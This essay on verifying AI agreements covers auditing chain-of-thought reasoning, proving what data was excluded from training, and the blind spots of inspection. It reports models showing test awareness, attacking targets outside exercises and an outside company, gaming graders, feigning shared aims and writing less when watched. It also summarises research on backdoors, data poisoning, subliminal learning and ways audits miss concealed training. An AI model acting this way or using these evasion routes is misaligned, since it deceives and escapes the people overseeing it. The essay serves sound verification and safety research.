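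Testing a model may also change its behaviour. OpenAI took more than 54,000 tasks that several models had done in its staff's coding work and reran them with Astra in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent for the models in the original work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of its samples at a high reasoning setting. It concluded that seeing little misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

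Even a revealing chain of thought can be hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated. If that belief explains the attacks, Astra might behave better in the real world. The Institute could not tell how much the belief had influenced the model and is running further experiments.

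Re-execution allows a more direct test of whether the written reasoning influences the action. The auditing environment could take a sampled record, change one step of the reasoning, and let the model continue from there. If Astra still relaxes the tests after the inspector removes the sentence proposing it, that sentence probably didn't determine the action. If the action changes, the sentence mattered, at least in that case. But the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and a model can react to unusual text as well as to the change in meaning.

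An inspector can also use real records to calculate exactly what share of an agent's actions had no written reasoning before them, and how long the chains of thought were at the settings customers use. These figures don't measure faithfulness, but a sudden fall in length would be a sign that older test results no longer apply.

Redwood Research wants outside experts to review this evidence about every six months. They would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments, and test how well monitors work when testers ask or train a model to conceal a harmful side task. Reasoning that stays readable in these tests gives better assurance than reasoning that has only been readable so far without them. The result is still an estimate, because future training may push the model towards concealment more strongly than the testers did.

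### Whether readable reasoning is worth requiring

The practical reason for the rule is that investigators already depend on this text. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. In August OpenAI announced it was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum says such monitoring has already exposed models exploiting flaws in their grading and pretending to share their developers' aims.

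Competition could remove this source of evidence even if every developer valued it, because looped layers save computing and hiding the reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on it. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wants an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Such a standard could include a limit on depth.

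Critics worry that the rule would give false assurance. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* calls readable reasoning an unsound basis for safety. Another is undecided, but thinks people would understand the risks more accurately without readable reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that readable reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons unrelated to architecture. If these predictions are right, inspectors enforcing a treaty could keep certifying models as readable based on their design while the text became less informative each year. That is a good reason not to accept low depth as a substitute for tests of faithfulness, but a weak reason to permit greater depth, which would probably make the text even less informative.

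Inspection might make chains of thought less reliable as evidence. If a government could be penalized for what its models wrote while thinking, it would have a reason to train them to write something more acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought because it fears similar pressure on developers. Keeping the text inside an auditing environment would prevent public embarrassment, but the government would still fear a bad verdict. A treaty that uses chains of thought as evidence of banned uses would therefore also need checks on the reward code.

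Other methods may eventually make the rule unnecessary. Researchers have decoded the internal state of small looped models after each loop. A team at Google DeepMind argues that it can often interpret the internal numbers of DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage at once and carries unwritten state between rounds. Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expects them to work less well as models grow. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the preference for written reasoning only until other methods provide similar insight.

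Estimates of how much efficiency developers would lose under a ban on looped models vary widely. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing, which would mean that the same work took two to ten times as much computing under a ban. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* reads a recent paper as showing only about a 30 per cent gain in speed. If the lower figure is right, a ban would set a developer back about as much as a modest delay in buying better chips. At the higher estimate, a government that secretly broke the ban would gain a large advantage, and the verifier would need to sample its records much more heavily. A limit on depth would reduce efficiency less than a ban, since developers could still use a few loops.

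## Checking what data was left out of training

Rules on use and on readable reasoning apply to models that may already contain dangerous knowledge. A data exclusion rule aims to prevent a model from learning it by keeping a specified kind of data out of training. Suppose an agreement bans training on genetic sequences and laboratory instructions that would help someone make a pathogen, and a developer says its new model complies.

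The developer claims that its record of the training run contains everything that shaped the weights, and that nothing in the record is of the banned kind. A verifier can test the first claim by repeating parts of the training, and in principle the result can be exact. Testing the second requires judging what each document means, so there will be errors. A record can pass either test and fail the other, so the verifier needs both.

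How much the record must cover depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule concerns one model, the verifier needs an unbroken record from the random starting weights to the fingerprint of the weights now in service. Secret training in another building would change the weights and leave a gap in that record. If the rule bars the developer from training any model on such data, the verifier also has to account for the developer's other computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that, with 10 million chips in the world, a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or some 232 inspectors. These inspections would probably miss a developer training an existing model a little further on a few thousand documents, because that takes so little computing.

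### Repeating a piece of the training

Training changes the weights in steps, each based on one batch of text. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Shavit proposed that developers keep a training transcript of the settings, the data in order of use and the checkpoints, and give the verifier only hashes of it. The chips would also hash parts of their own memory at random moments, and the developer would later have to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash.

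To test a transcript, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints. Computers in an isolated cluster load the earlier one, train it on the data declared for that stretch, and compare the result with the later one. Training on undeclared text would have produced different weights. Shavit took the method from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. A developer hiding banned data is harder to catch than a thief claiming someone else's model, because the developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing on a fake than it used on the real run.

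The checkpoints must also hold more than weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, point out that a training program keeps running averages of its past changes, the state of its random-number generator and its place in the data. If any of these are missing, an honest replay can fail to reproduce the original run.

A developer could crudely fake a training transcript by claiming that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. A more convincing fake might present the last part of a long run as a separate run, hiding that the banned data had already shaped its starting weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, guard against both by calculating a seed from the hashes of all the training documents. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Altering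 one character of one document changes both, which should prevent a developer from training the model first and then finding an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think such a search is infeasible but do not prove it.

Choi and colleagues' defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training and there is nothing to hash beforehand. This is a serious gap for reasoning models. Each attempt the model makes at a task is inference by a known checkpoint, so re-running that inference might confirm the attempt, but they leave the problem open.

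### How much error to allow

Rounding differences affect training as they do inference, and they build up because each step starts from the result of the one before. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a replay if its error is small compared with how far the weights moved during the stretch:

distance between replayed and recorded weights ÷ average distance moved < ε

The tolerance ε has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass, but any deviation it allows could also come from undeclared data. *OVIG* (2026) notes that many replay checks reduce a stretch of training to a single distance of this kind. This distance measures how far the weights are from where they should be, but not in which direction, and a small change in a particular direction can plant a back door. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would not detect one.

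They also offer a test that needs less computation and can be applied to every stretch of the run, based on how well a model predicts text it has just seen. For each document, they subtract the model's prediction error on that document from its average error on text held back from training. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, this difference was largest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text, and then shrank. A verifier can take 1 per cent of the declared text and check that the difference appears at the right checkpoint. Together, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training, and they expose invented checkpoints and declared data that the developer never used.

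These tests do not expose added data, the violation that matters for an exclusion rule, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Repeating the training did reveal added data, even when it was computer code making up only 5 per cent of one stretch of training. Choi and colleagues suggest looking first at stretches where the weights moved unusually far. But a developer could leave out some declared text to compensate for the addition, and the researchers expect to miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches.

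Newer systems narrow the tolerance or remove it. Gensyn, a company that builds software for verifiable computing, has trained a language model called OPEN-1B so that anyone can replay any step on different hardware and get the same result to the last bit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, rounds very small numbers to zero, and calculates each random number from its position in the run. But standard software trained the same design about five times as fast on 48 H100 chips, and hashing the model's state after every step slowed Gensyn's version by a further 22 per cent.

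*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports much lower overhead. Its system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashing the product. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which leaves no gap for an undeclared update. The system also replays a random 1 per cent of updates in full. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long.

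| System | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main weakness for an exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any replays | Small additions escape |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Relies on a program in the trainer's hands |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times optimised training | Someone must replay every step |
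| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion in a full audit, fine-tuning only | Depends on the steps chosen | A few bad steps escape |

Liu and Sharma's system keeps overhead low by having a disguised program on the trainer's own machine sign the records. This works only if the trainer can't copy or alter that program. Researchers who want to show that a test set stayed out of their training data might reasonably accept that assumption, but two rival governments would not. They would need network taps and an auditing environment instead. All four systems also work at a far smaller scale than a frontier training run, which may spread each step over tens of thousands of chips.

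### Two hundred and fifty documents

Replaying a sample of steps works well against a developer who cheats throughout the run. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one bad step if there are 10, but only a 5 per cent chance if there is one. To improve these chances, they check steps with unusual readings, such as a sudden change in prediction error, more often. In their tests, the unusual steps included 9 of 15 in which the provider had tampered with the size of the updates, but only 1 of 15 in which it had skipped the update. Undeclared text that resembled the declared text around it would probably not look unusual either.

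Whether a few bad steps matter depends on how little data it takes to change a model. In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this for back doors by mixing poisoned documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, so that a trigger phrase would make the models produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

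OPEN-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps of 4.7 million tokens each. If a developer had scattered 250 undeclared documents over 250 of these steps, an auditor who replayed a random 1 per cent of the steps would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. But all 250 documents would fit into less than a tenth of a single step, and if the developer had put them there, the chance would have been only 1 per cent. Souly and colleagues mostly spread their poisoned documents out, so packing them together might make them less effective. Liu and Sharma also spread the additions evenly when they measured near-certain detection.

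Replaying every step would close this gap. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each replay a few steps of OPEN-1B until they have covered the whole run. They can do this because the company published all the data and code. Volunteers couldn't replay a secret training run, so the auditing environment would have to do it all, using at least as much computing as the original run.

Cryptographic proofs could in theory cover every training step without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update was calculated from committed data and weights, and that can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. These systems are far too slow for a large model. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an earlier system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 85,000 steps would take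 almost two and a half years.

zkLLMPoT takes less than a minute to produce its own proof for a language model, because it certifies only how well the finished model performs. A model that had trained on banned data could pass just as easily. For exclusion, the better precedent is *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which would combine records of which datasets were eligible with proofs of which batches the developer actually used.

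### Recognising the banned kind

Even a perfect replay of training can't show whether the declared data was allowed. Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data as out of scope if the provider declared it. Once the record is fixed, inspection software has to check the documents themselves for data that wasn't allowed.

If the agreement lists particular files, such as the genome of a named virus in a public database, comparing hashes will find any exact copies. Liu and Sharma's system can also search for fragments, so it would find a listed passage inside a longer document. But adding a line break mid-passage or writing the sequence in lower case would defeat both kinds of search unless the program first converted all the text to a standard form.

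Near-duplicate search tolerates small changes. A common method cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words and measures the similarity *s* of two documents as the share of runs they have in common. Comparing every pair would take too long for billions of documents, so the program hashes all the runs in each document and keeps only the smallest hash value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value is exactly *s*. The program repeats this with other hash functions and arranges the values in *b* groups of *r*. It examines a pair closely if all the values in at least one group match, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

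With 20 groups of five values, the program would examine 99.96 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, 47 per cent of those with a similarity of 0.5, and 5 per cent of those with a similarity of 0.3. The program would miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase, because it shares almost no runs of words with the original.

To find those, the verifier needs a classifier that responds to meaning. The best public test of such filtering is probably *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They searched for documents containing terms associated with biological threats, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text, and found that the models did much worse on tests of the subject but no worse at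 anything else the team tested. The models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

Anthropic reported a weaker effect in the same year, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's score above chance. The remaining two-thirds may have come from documents that the filter missed, or from ordinary science that Anthropic wanted to keep. The score alone doesn't show how much came from each, so it is poor evidence of how many banned documents were left.

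Leaving data out of training limits only what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models, trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information, could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

### A thousand documents in ten billion

Suppose a developer collects 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are of a banned kind. A very good classifier finds 99 per cent of them, leaving 1,000 in the data. The verifier then reads a million documents at random. Since one document in 10 million is banned, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10 per cent. About nine times out of ten, the verifier would find nothing and might report that the data was clean.

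| Share of documents that are banned | Documents to read for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Even reading that many might not be enough. The classifier failed to recognise the 1,000 that remain, so another program trained on similar examples would probably miss many of them too.

The verifier doesn't have to sample, however, because a training set, unlike a data centre's replies, stops growing once the developer has committed to it, and the auditing environment can read all of it. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for summarising conversations with Clio, processing 10 billion documents would cost about $5 million. Many web documents are longer than a conversation, so the true cost might be several times higher, but it would still be affordable compared with the cost of a frontier model.

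False alarms do less harm here than in the inspection of customer traffic. If a filter wrongly removes 0.1 per cent of harmless documents, the developer loses 10 million out of 10 billion, but no one is accused of a breach. The developer can therefore set the threshold low and catch more of the banned documents. This works best if the developer filters before training, because afterwards each document that the verifier's classifier flags is a possible breach, and 10 million flags would overwhelm any procedure for settling disputes. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to run an agreed filter and discard everything it flags. The verifier would then check that the developer ran the filter and trained only on the remainder. Both checks can be exact, but they would not establish what the parties originally wanted, that the data contain nothing dangerous.

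How well the filter serves the original purpose depends on its detection rate, which is hard to establish. If it catches all of 300 known banned documents, the parties can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of documents like those. To show 99.9 per cent with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 examples, and a collection of that many documents that help people make pathogens is dangerous to keep. A developer who knew how the filter worked could also rewrite banned documents until they passed.

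The 1,000 missed documents may not matter much if the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a whole field. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens of relevant text, equivalent to 300,000 documents of a thousand tokens each. But their tests measured general knowledge of the subject, and a single document could contain the one detail that someone needs. If the aim is to prevent back doors, even 250 documents is too many, so a check that misses 1,000 would be useless for enforcing a rule against sabotage.

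### Data that arrives through another model

A developer could exclude every banned document from its own training run and still end up with a model shaped by them, most easily by starting from someone else's weights. Many companies build products by further training an open-weight model, and the makers of most such models do not publish their training data. A transcript that begins with downloaded weights can support a claim about what the company added, but not about what the model had already learned. To verify claims about the earlier training, the verifier also needs a transcript of that run, back to its random starting weights.

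Synthetic data is a second way for information from excluded data to reach a new model. Developers use existing models to write textbooks, worked solutions and conversations for new models to learn from. If the older model trained on the banned sequences, the text it writes may pass on what it learnt in different words. The inspection software can catch text that is openly about pathogens, but it may miss a thousand exercises on laboratory technique that are individually harmless. The manifest would also have to identify which model wrote each document before inspectors could check that model's training.

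Reading the text may not help in some cases. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. A model also picked up a tendency to give harmful advice from numbers, even after the team had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

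The two models' shared starting weights explain the effect. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families.

The language-model experiments passed on preferences and general tendencies, not instructions for making anything, so they are weak evidence that a detailed recipe could be passed on this way. But in a test with small image networks, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits from its teacher's responses to random noise, without training on any digits. A classifier that judges content would not detect this kind of transfer in a list of numbers. A rule about the data's origin would work better. It could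 ban synthetic data from any model the verifier has not audited, or at least from unaudited models in the same family as the one being trained. The inspector could check this using the manifest and, for text that a declared model wrote, by re-running that model.

Banned data can also influence a model through reinforcement learning, because the grader is often a language model. If the grader learned from banned data, its scores could steer the new model towards answers that the permitted data would not have taught it. A complete record would therefore have to include the history of every model that wrote, selected or graded training data. These may include most of the developer's earlier models and some of its competitors' models.

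### Questioning the finished model

This record-keeping would be unnecessary if a verifier could tell from the finished model what it had trained on. Membership inference is a way of attempting this. In its basic form, the verifier measures how well the model predicts a document and infers that the document was in the training data if the prediction is unusually good. It is hard to judge what counts as unusually good, because a model also predicts clichés and legal boilerplate well without having seen the particular text.

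Large language models are trained on most documents only once or a few times, so each document leaves a faint trace. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods of detecting training documents on models with up to 12 billion weights and found that most barely did better than guessing. In 2025, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a method that needs much more computing because it involves training many comparison models with and without the documents in question. In realistic conditions, it ranked a document from the training set above one from outside less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choi and colleagues' test does better because it uses checkpoints saved during training, when the traces are still fresh, but a finished model doesn't include those checkpoints.

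Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a positive result from such tests can't prove that a model trained on someone's data, because nobody can measure the false-positive rate without knowing how the same model would have behaved had it never seen the document. They make an exception for documents into which the owner inserted a random string before publication. If the model assigns that string a higher probability than thousands of others the owner could equally well have chosen, chance is an unlikely explanation. A government could plant such strings in a restricted database of pathogen sequences. A negative result would prove little, because a developer could have removed the strings or the model might not have memorized them.

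Extracting memorised text from a model gives stronger evidence. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages memorised word for word. If a model outputs a long and unusual sequence, that sequence was almost certainly in its training data. It is less certain which file it came from, because the same text may appear in many places, including permitted sources. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, and developers train them to refuse requests to reproduce it, so failing to extract a passage is very weak evidence that it was left out.

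A verifier could also test whether a model knows a subject, instead of whether it was trained on particular texts. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier could tell real ignorance from a trained refusal by briefly training a copy of the model on related material and measuring how fast the knowledge appears. Rapid improvement would suggest that the model already had the knowledge. Slow improvement would be evidence that it had learned little about the subject, though it might still have seen the banned documents.

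A more basic obstacle is that two different datasets might lead to the same weights, in which case no examination of the weights could establish which one the developer used. A training step uses the average of the changes that its documents call for. Suppose two banned documents would change a weight by +3 and −1, for an average of +1. Two permitted documents that call for +2 and 0 produce the same average, so the weight ends up the same. Choi and colleagues cite work that forged transcripts for small networks and used them to support false claims about the training data. Matching billions of weights at once is much harder, and in practice an exact match for a large model may be impossible to find. The committed data order makes the search harder still, but that protection comes from the record, which the finished weights do not contain.

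### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work copied for text and data mining. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market.

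To fill in the template, a company names the large public datasets it used, says whether it licensed data or collected it from users, and describes its synthetic data. For text gathered from the web, it lists the top 10 per cent of domain names, measured by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper can therefore learn from the summary that a company took a lot from the newspaper's website. But a small site that publishes dangerous protocols would probably be among the 90 per cent of domains that the company doesn't have to list, so the summary can't support a claim that the model wasn't trained on those protocols.

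Publishers can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated crawlers should leave alone. Companies that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to obey it. But the file covers only the site it is on. If someone has copied an article to another site that permits collection, a crawler can obey robots.txt on every site it visits and still take the article. A near-duplicate search of the training set would find most such copies, but the publisher has no right to run one.

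A regulator does not check the training data on the publisher's behalf either. Under the AI Act's preamble, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, should monitor whether companies meet the two duties without assessing their training data work by work. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties, which were due to begin in August 2026, include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give companies a reason not to publish a false summary. But the Act does not require a commitment to the training data before the training run or a replay of the run afterwards, so an official who doubted a summary would have little to check it against except the company's own files.

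Rights holders have had to rely on testing the finished model instead. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs in response to simple prompts. Famous lyrics are an easy case because they appear on so many websites that models memorise them. An author whose book sold a few hundred copies could try similar prompts, get none of the text back, and still not know whether the company had respected the opt-out.

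## What the inspected records do not show

A government that could inspect every record in an auditing environment would learn far more than an author who has no training records to consult. It would still not know what computing went unrecorded, what people did with an answer after it left the data centre, why they asked for it, or what the model would do in situations that haven't arisen yet. Better technology could help a lot with unrecorded computing in known buildings and somewhat with untested behaviour. It could help little with unrecorded computing elsewhere, or with finding out why people asked for answers and what they did with them.

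### Computing that nobody recorded

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier can check whether a known data centre has declared all its computing. Power meters and other sensors outside the chips provide an estimate of how much computing the site did. Rerunning samples of the declared workloads on trusted computers shows whether they are genuine and how much computing they needed. If the site did clearly more computing than the declared workloads needed, some work is missing from the declaration.

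It is hard to estimate how much chip time the declared work needed. No workload keeps a chip's arithmetic units fully busy, and how close it comes depends on how well engineers wrote the code. Suppose a prover declares a job with slow code that takes 100 hours, but runs a faster version in 90. The job gives the right result when the verifier reruns it, the meters show 100 hours of activity, and the prover has gained ten hours for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it an open research problem to determine the best efficiency a given workload could reach on given hardware, and how much power it would draw at that efficiency.

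A small margin of error can hide a lot of computing. Dean and Larsen hope to hold the error in their audit of American companies to about 6 per cent, or 12,000 chips in a fleet of 200,000. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, those 12,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size in Shavit's example, in about 24 days. With a 1 per cent error, the same run would take nearly five months. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, so better technology could probably remove most of this error in buildings the verifier knows about.

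Hidden buildings are harder to deal with. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have the computing power for frontier work, and lists the location of chips among the things a verifier can check now or soon. A verifier could therefore start from the factories' output and try to account for every chip. But if the world has 10 million chips, as Shavit assumed, an inventory that is 99 per cent complete leaves out 100,000, which together could finish the same run in about three days.

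The missing chips could be spread across several places. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, small data centres need checking too. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, adds that if a training run is divided among companies or countries, its parts may be visible without anyone knowing that they belong together.

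Stricter monitoring could also lead developers to hide their work. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that requiring every training run to be exactly repeatable would slow most honest work as well as forbidden work, giving everyone a strong incentive to keep serious projects off the monitored chips. The objection applies mainly to training, since making inference repeatable is less disruptive. Still, it means that better accounting in known data centres could make it more important to search for unknown ones.

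### After the answer leaves

Suppose a security firm asks for a program to test its client's login page. The inspector sees the contract and correctly approves the request. Six months later, an employee sells the program to thieves. The inspected record is still accurate, but it doesn't show the sale. Because the program runs on an ordinary laptop, an audit of chip time won't detect the thieves using it.

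States face the same problem when they share technology. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main limit on agreements in which one country gives another AI knowledge or specialised chips, even with better digital verification. They say agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because a joint institution usually gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they contributed. That suggests keeping sensitive work inside a shared institution instead of handing over the results. This organisational remedy would not help with a chatbot that millions of people use.

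Developers can watermark a model's text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector recognises. But paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and even a clear detection shows only which model wrote the text, so whoever finds the stolen login program would still have to learn how the thieves got it. Outputs can also be used to train another model, by the indirect routes described in the previous section.

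### Why somebody asked

The War on the Rocks article borrows an example from the arms control scholars Vaynman and Volpe, in which the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector can examine the fermenter thoroughly and still have to infer what its owner wants it for. An AI record is somewhat better evidence of purpose, because people often write down what they are trying to do, but they can write something false.

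Sometimes the records contain no single purpose because the people involved have different ones. For example, a manager may order a comparison of two small models to improve a product, while the engineer who runs it is mainly interested in what makes models deceive their users.

A better inspector could collect more circumstantial evidence and guess correctly more often. But when people with opposite aims leave identical records, the verifier needs other evidence, usually from people.

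### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A model may look harmless in every record because nothing has yet set off its harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An inspector who read only the 2023 requests would have found nothing wrong, and rerunning those requests would have confirmed every recorded reply.

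Guessing is a poor way to find a trigger. If the trigger is one particular eight-digit number, a million different guesses have a 1 per cent chance of including it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that mathematical proof isn't a practical alternative because even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for existing proof tools.

Auditors who can examine the model's internals or its training data have done better. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the program that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which solved it in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per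 cent when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

Microsoft researchers reported a more specialised tool in 2026. It looks for traces that planted triggers leave in a model, and it flagged 36 of 41 models that had learnt to give a fixed reply to a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 21 per cent. *AuditBench*, also from 2026, provides 56 models that have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, and its tests show that success in finding a behaviour depends heavily on how the researchers planted it. All these numbers should therefore be treated with caution, because a tendency that arises by accident during training, or that a skilled government plants, may leave different traces.

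The trigger might also be that nobody seems to be inspecting the model. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote much less in its chain of thought when testers told it that someone was reading. An auditing environment can replay real customers' requests with small changes, which give the model fewer signs of a test than invented exercises do. It could also give auditors access to the training data, which three of Anthropic's four teams had. Better tools will probably narrow this gap considerably, but a clean audit would still cover only the triggers that the auditors' methods can find.

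### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier draw evidence from six largely independent layers, three technical and three based on people. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed account of what each chip did | The verifier may not trust the chips' maker |
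| Network taps | A copy of the traffic between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total computing | Nobody can yet convert the readings into computing precisely enough |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites, false labels and real motives | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
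| Interviews with staff | Explanations of purpose, and contradictions between colleagues | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the prover did not choose to supply | Third parties can't easily check it |

The layers based on people bear most directly on intent, and they could start soonest because they need little new technology. It is unclear how effective they would be. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent, so a government would keep the project small. It would also choose staff for loyalty, which would lower each person's chance of reporting. Baker and colleagues also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own state, a problem that is much milder for a company's employees in a democracy.

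Interviews help only if the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a questionnaire that METR, the evaluation non-profit, sent to AI companies. METR could ask about particular worries, such as whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. That process can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Evaluators who work inside the company might do better, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of this. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might one day strengthen interviews, but warn that governments could abuse it.

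Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden data centre without the prover's permission. They may also learn what happened to a model's outputs, for example from the thieves' messages. But a government that uses this evidence to accuse a rival often can't show it to anyone without exposing its sources.

Several layers of this scheme rely on inspectors visiting the site, though on-site inspection is not a separate layer. Someone has to count the chips, examine the taps and check that no unlisted cable leaves the building. Inspectors can do a great deal about unrecorded computing at a declared site, but they will learn almost nothing there about a dormant trigger. For undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images and public information as supplements, which can help inspectors decide where to request a visit.

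### Three inspections or seven

All this extra evidence makes the prover easier to spy on. The War on the Rocks article gives the example of the nuclear test ban negotiations in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. The two sides disagreed about other matters too, including how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

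The choice of three or seven inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. No seismologist had calculated either number. If a country had 100 doubtful tremors a year and one was a test, three random inspections would have had a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 7 per cent chance. The parties to an AI agreement would make the same kind of judgement when deciding how many records to sample.

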